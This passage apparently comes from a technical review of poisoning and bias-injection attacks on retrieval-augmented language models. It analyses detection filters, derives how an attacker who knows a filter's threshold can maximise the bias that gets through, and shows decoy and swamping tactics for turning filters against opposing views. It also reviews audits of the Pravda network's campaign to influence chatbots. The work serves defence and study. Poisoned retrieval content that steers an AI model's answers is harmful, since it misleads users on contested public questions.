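Filling the whole set may matter even more than variety. RAGDefender was the most effective filter on average against the two-in-ten attack of Zhang and colleagues. When the attacker could fill all five places, both *PoisonedRAG* and the more varied attack succeeded more than 90% of the time despite RAGDefender, about as often as with no defence. The two studies used different language models, but a filter that relies on a benign majority has little basis for identifying poisoned passages once that majority is gone. Bias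 injection with five or more passages usually leaves no benign majority.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, 2026) divided a false claim among five passages that each support it weakly. They tested 108 combinations of dataset, retriever, language model and other settings, and estimated the effect of each factor. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points, presumably because more of the weak passages reached the model together. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the success rate by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy as well raised it by 11.

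Their evidence that the attack is hard to detect is weaker. They scored the passages with their own measure and didn't run any existing detector. The measure gives the most points for stating the false claim directly, so an attack designed to avoid direct statements will score low. The finding about clean databases is more useful because it suggests that adding independent sources could dilute an attack. Adding sources may help less against bias injection, where most injected passages were more relevant than every benign one.

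The opposite approach is to prevent the model from combining passages. Zhang and colleagues propose having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a majority vote. This made their attack less successful, but it also lowered accuracy on questions that require several passages. Qian found that a similar vote among five passages reduced the success rate of the single-document attack from 57.5% to 38.2%, but took five times as much computation. Against bias injection, a vote could make matters worse, because an attacker who supplies four of the five passages wins it.

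### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth is fundamental, because a successful attack must have an abnormal influence on the answer. Their argument is persuasive when a few injected passages have to overrule a majority that agrees on the truth. It is less persuasive for bias injection, where the attacker's passages can be the majority and there is no agreed answer for judging which influence is abnormal. The total variation bound derived earlier gives a trade-off for polarization scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a usable test exists.

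The newer attacks don't disprove the claim, even for false answers. The two passages that Zhang and colleagues inject still change the answer, and removing either should break the deduction. The attack shows that a passage's share of attention can be a poor measure of its influence, so a signal can exist without being easy to find.

Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attack could produce a signal that exists in principle but would take too long to compute. In cryptography, for example, a pseudorandom generator can expand 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings can occur, so a defender with unlimited time could check whether a string is one of them and would almost never be wrong. The total variation distance between the generator's output and truly random strings is therefore close to 1. But if the generator is well designed,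 any known practical defender has an advantage close to zero, meaning it does not do noticeably better than guessing.

It is unclear whether an attacker could hide the influence of natural-language passages in the same way. When the retrieved set is small, the defender can run the language model on every combination of passages and see directly how each one affects the answer, an option with no counterpart in the cryptographic example. Five passages have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024, so this takes a lot of computation but is possible. On a contested question, however, benign passages also change the answer, and these runs alone would not show which changes came from an attacker.

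## Which side gains from detection, and in which settings?

Wu and Saxena published their attack together with a defence, and write that this keeps either side from gaining an asymmetric advantage. Publishing both also lets each side learn which statistic the detector uses. If that statistic is the polarization score of a single passage, a simple model is enough to test the claim.

### How much bias gets past a threshold

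Suppose benign passages' scores on a question are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and injected passages' scores have mean $s$ and the same spread. The operator drops every passage that scores above a threshold $t$ and replaces it with an average benign one, which scores 0. The attacker knows $t$ and chooses $s$. The numbers below illustrate the trade-off and don't describe any real system.

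An injected passage adds its score to the set if it stays below the threshold, and adds nothing if the filter drops it. The average bias that survives per injected passage is therefore

$$B(s)=s\,\Phi(t-s)-\varphi(t-s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ the normal density. The factor $\Phi(t-s)$ is the share of injected passages that get through. The formula subtracts $\varphi(t-s)$ because those passages are the milder ones. If the attacker leans further, the filter drops more passages, and the best choice of $s$ is where $\Phi(t-s)=t\,\varphi(t-s)$.

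| False-positive rate | Threshold | Attacker's best lean | Injected passages removed | Bias that survives | Shift the filter causes without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 2.2 | 18% | 1.52 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.7 | 25% | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.3 | 38% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.3 | 49% | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Without a filter, the only limit on the attacker would be how far a truthful article can lean. With a filter set to a 1% false-positive rate, leaning by more than about 1.7 standard deviations of the benign scores reduces the bias that gets through. An attacker who ignores the filter and leans by 3 standard deviations gets only 0.43 standard deviations of bias through, less than half of what an attacker who accounts for the filter does. At a 5% rate, these figures are 0.10 for the attacker who ignores the filter and 0.45 for the one who accounts for it.

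Wu and Saxena's claim therefore holds in a loose sense. The filter limits the bias, which leaves the operator much better off even if the attacker knows the exact threshold, but some bias survives at every threshold in the table.

A lower cap removes more benign passages, all from one side, so the filter itself shifts a clean set (last column). At a 10% false-positive rate, it moves every clean set by 0.18 in one direction to stop an attacker from moving some sets by more than 0.24 in the other. An operator who doesn't know which side the attacker favours would have to cut both extremes. The two shifts would then cancel if benign scores are symmetric, but the filter would remove twice as many benign passages and make every debate look milder than it is.

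The best threshold depends on how common attacks are. If the attacker fills the whole retrieved set on one question in 100, the average bias per question from the attacker and the filter together is about 0.02 at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 0.04 at 1% and 0.11 at 5%, so the most lenient threshold, 0.1%, is best. If the attacker targets one question in ten, the averages are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.14, so the 1% threshold is best.

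### False alarms when attacks are rare

The same threshold can also serve as an alarm that calls in a human reviewer. If injected passages make up a share $\pi$ of everything the detector screens, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The next table uses a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacker who ignores the detector leans by 3 standard deviations, and the detector flags 75% of the injected passages. The one who knows the threshold leans by 1.7, and it flags about 25%.

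| Injected share of screened passages | Real alarms, attacker ignores the detector | Real alarms, attacker knows the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 2% |

This problem doesn't show up in the guessing game described earlier, because half of the sets in it are poisoned. In the bottom row, for half of the alarms to be real against the better-informed attacker, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 4,000 while still flagging a quarter of the injected passages. The attacker could respond to the more lenient threshold by making the passages lean further.

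Thornton reports how many alerts two detectors would produce each day at fixed false-positive rates. One is the rare-word detector mentioned earlier. The other, called query pattern differential, compares how often a document turns up for sensitive questions and for harmless ones:

$$\mathrm{QPD}(d)=\frac{\text{retrievals for sensitive questions}}{\text{retrievals for sensitive and harmless questions}}.$$

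A score near 1 means that the system retrieves the document almost only for sensitive questions.

| Detector | Corpus | False-positive rate | Alerts per day | Attack documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query pattern | Security forum | 0.01% | 6.8 | 16.7% |
| Query pattern | Wikipedia | 0.01% | 9.7 | 66.7% |
| Rare words | Security forum | 0.1% | 68 | 66.7% |
| Rare words | Wikipedia | 0.1% | 97 | 100% |

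The alert counts are the number of documents in the corpus multiplied by the false-positive rate, so they apply to a system that checks each document once a day. A system that screens 20 candidates for each of 10,000 questions a day makes 200,000 checks, which would produce 20 false alerts a day at the lower rate and 200 at the higher. The detection rates are less certain. Thornton calls these results exploratory, and all four rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests the test had few attack documents.

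Thornton's attack documents contained harmful instructions, so a reviewer could confirm an alert by reading the document. But reading a truthful article against carbon limits wouldn't show a reviewer whether an attacker wrote it. The query pattern wouldn't help much either, because an honest page on a narrow dispute also turns up mainly when someone asks about that dispute.

### Honest minorities and honest campaigns

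A detector that flags unusual scores will flag minority views, because a minority's scores are unusual by definition. Suppose each of 20 benign passages takes one of two positions, and passages with the same position have the same score. If a share $p$ of the passages take the minority position, each of those lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations from the average score.

| Minority passages among 20 | Distance from the average |
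|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 |

A threshold of 2.33 standard deviations would remove every minority passage if there were three or fewer, and none if there were four. With one, two or three minority passages, the false-positive rate would be 5%, 10% or 15% respectively, although the operator chose the threshold to give 1%. The normal distribution gives the wrong rate when opinions fall into two groups of unequal size.

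An honest campaign can be just as hard to tell from an attack. Before a vote on carbon limits, a trade association or an environmental group might publish ten well-sourced articles that answer the voters' question directly. The articles would all take the same side, rank near the top and resemble each other. If the group used a language model to help write them, their style would also match that of Wu and Saxena's injected passages.

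Wu and Saxena define the threat as the "covert, unauthorized redistribution of retrieved stances by an external adversary". No score calculated from the text can establish whether the publisher acted covertly or without authorisation. An investigator would need other evidence, such as common ownership of apparently unrelated sites or accounts that posted on the same day.

### Can an attacker turn the filter against the other side?

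If a filter removes passages that look suspicious, an attacker might try to make the opposing passages look suspicious. BiasDef seems vulnerable to this because it removes every passage above its relevance cut-off, regardless of which view it supports.

An attacker who wants the answer to favour regulation could exploit the simplified version of BiasDef from the earlier example, which has ten passages and two score bands. In this case, the four most relevant passages all oppose regulation, but the attacker wrote three of them as decoys. The next four are injected passages in favour, and the last two are benign, one on each side. The divergence peaks just below the fourth passage at 1.31, the same value as in the earlier example, so the filter drops the three decoys and the benign passage ranked among them. The model then receives five passages that support regulation, four of them injected.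 Without the filter, it would have received four passages against regulation and one in favour.

To do this, the attacker would need nearly twice as many passages and would have to place the two groups on opposite sides of a cut-off that also depends on benign passages they may not be able to read. If the decoys got past the filter, they would push the answer away from the one the attacker wants.

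An attacker who can fill most of the candidate pool doesn't need decoys if the operator uses that pool to estimate the distribution of benign scores. Suppose 15 of the pool's 20 passages are injected and have scores close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the five benign ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pool then has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.68. A filter that removes everything more than 2.33 standard deviations from the mean would keep practically all the injected passages. On average, it would remove the 20% of benign passages that score below −0.84, on the opposing side, but only the roughly 1% that score above 2.34, on the attacker's side. Statisticians use the term swamping when outliers make ordinary data look abnormal in this way.

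Wu and Saxena did not test whether an attacker can provoke BiasDef in this way, and neither did the studies of adaptive attackers described earlier. These examples show that such filters can in principle be provoked this way, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

### How the setting changes the balance

In a private corpus that only staff can edit, the operator knows who wrote each document and can keep a clean copy for setting the threshold. But attacks there are probably rare, so most alarms would be false. Detection is more useful when outsiders can add to a vetted corpus, because the operator can screen only their contributions. If outsiders wrote 2,000 of 100,000 passages, screening only those at a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 1,000. On the open web, nearly every author is an outsider, and without clean data the injected passages can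 raise the threshold meant to catch them.

A given filter protects answers better on settled questions than on contested ones, because the cap in the model is measured in standard deviations of the benign scores. If that standard deviation is 0.15 on a contested question and 0.05 on a settled one, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate lets through a bias of 0.14 per injected passage on the contested question and 0.05 on the settled one. The filter is also most likely to remove honest dissent on settled questions, since the few pages that disagree with a consensus have extreme scores.

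The share of injected passages in the retrieved set has a larger effect. At the 1% rate, an attacker with one of the five places can shift the set's average by at most 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 for an attacker with all five. Benign passages also limit the damage because they can still give the model the other side's arguments, an effect the polarization score doesn't measure. If the attacker fills every place, only the filter limits the damage.

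An attacker who knows about the detector but not its exact threshold loses less than a tenth of the bias. Preparing for a 5% false-positive rate when the true rate is 1% leads the attacker to lean by 1.3 and keep a bias of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for the best choice. Preparing for 1% when the true rate is 5% leaves 0.41 instead of 0.45. An attacker who doesn't know there is a filter, such as the one who leans by 3, loses half of the bias or more.

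Thornton's tests of hybrid retrieval, which combines embedding similarity with word matching, also suggest that knowing what the defence measures matters most. Each attack needed the system to retrieve two documents, which it did in 19 of 50 attacks when it used embeddings alone. Adding word matching reduced this to zero, because the attacker had optimised the documents only for embeddings. When the attacker optimised them for both measures, the hybrid retriever returned the two documents in all 25 trials, though in more than half of the trials they also turned up too often for harmless questions. This second test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, compared with 67,941 in the first, which made it easier for the attacker's documents to rank highly. Hybrid retrieval would probably do little to stop bias injection, since an article written to answer a question naturally contains the question's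 words.

An attacker who targets many questions leaves more evidence than one who targets a single question. In the earlier pooled test, a shift of half a standard deviation in a retrieved set raised the alarm only about 20% of the time. If the operator pools ten questions with the same shift, the test statistic is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large on average, and the alarm goes off about 94% of the time. But the operator has to choose the right ten questions, know the benign average for each, and orient the ten axes so that "positive" always means the same political side. An attacker who cares only about one referendum avoids this test.

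An injected page faces more competition when there are more benign pages on the same question. Suppose benign pages have an average relevance of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an injected page has a relevance of 0.80. On average, about 0.2 benign pages would outrank it if there were ten, 1.1 if there were 50, and 4.6 if there were 200. In this example, an even chance of keeping a single injected page out of the top five requires around 200 benign pages. Few disputes have that much coverage, and in some languages a dispute may have almost none.

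### Campaigns on the open web

Researchers have looked for effects of coordinated publishing on real chatbots, mostly in connection with the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, proposed that the network was trying to influence language models, a tactic it called LLM grooming. One of its reasons, as it recalls in its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, was that the sites published more than three million articles a year but were very awkward for people to use.

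In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, according to a later summary by Sadeghi, the audit's co-author. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes this. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

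The disagreement is partly about what the evidence means. In the peer-reviewed study, 34 answers cited the Pravda network, all in response to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. They conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. But an attacker who competes for places in a retrieved set should succeed first where there is little competition, so a modestly successful campaign would produce the same pattern. The researchers also note that someone can create a data void deliberately. Their finding is better evidence that such campaigns have a narrow reach than that they have no effect.

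Audits from 2026 give very different rates, mainly because they ask different questions and count different things. The British think tank Demos based its questions on 50 stories from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, gives the audit's main results, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports 3,000 answers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used topics with little or no mainstream coverage. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence studied questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*. The German broadcaster NDR tested 30 queries, as described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

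| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeats a false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Ten narrow and three widely debunked claims | Supports a false claim | 5% |
| The same study | The same | Cites the Pravda network | 8% |
| Demos | Stories from one sanctioned organisation | Uses its content in a way that could spread it | 16.6% |
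| GDI | Topics in data voids | Repeats contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70–71% |
| NATO centre | Latvian election, in Russian | Cites a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |
| NDR | 30 queries | Cites the Pravda network | 7% |

The 70% and 5% figures are compatible because GDI's researchers looked for topics where chatbots had few other sources. Some of the results also come from older or smaller models. OpenAI said the model tested in the Demos study was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT.

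The NATO study best illustrates why the number of benign pages matters. When the questions were about the Latvian election, hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4% of Latvian ones. For Sweden, they appeared in 20.9% of answers in Russian and at most 0.6% in each of the other four languages. Defence24 attributes the difference to decades of Russian-language publishing. Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources were to the Pravda network. Most of the influence in this sample therefore came from long-established publishers such as the Russian foreign ministry and Sputnik, which a detector of new or suddenly coordinated pages would miss.

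The wording of the question also mattered: 80% of answers cited at least one of these sources when researchers asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights. A slanted question can also tilt the retrieved set and make it look like an attack, even if nobody has changed the corpus.

None of these figures measures bias shift, because an audit can count citations and repeated claims but can't show what the chatbot would have answered if the sites had not existed. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced responses about Ukraine each month. This figure is even weaker evidence because it multiplies several rough estimates, the first of which appears to count one visit a month for each person who uses chatbots for news.

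Most of the audits also concern false claims, which are easier to resist than slanted selections of facts. In the peer-reviewed study, about two thirds of the answers that cited the Pravda network without supporting its claims warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation. The rest presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports". When the question is open and the articles are truthful, the chatbot has no false claim to warn about, and it could reasonably present the articles as one side of a dispute.

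GDI suggests keeping a regularly updated list of sites that belong to known hostile state actors and excluding them from retrieval. Because this filters by publisher instead of opinion, it would not remove honest minority views just because they are unusual. It also works on a single question and needs no estimate of how benign passages score. But it would not stop an attacker who posts under a new name on a blog or wiki, as Wu and Saxena's attacker does. Centrum.cz reports that the Pravda network already uses Wikipedia in its manipulation, and an operator could hardly exclude Wikipedia.
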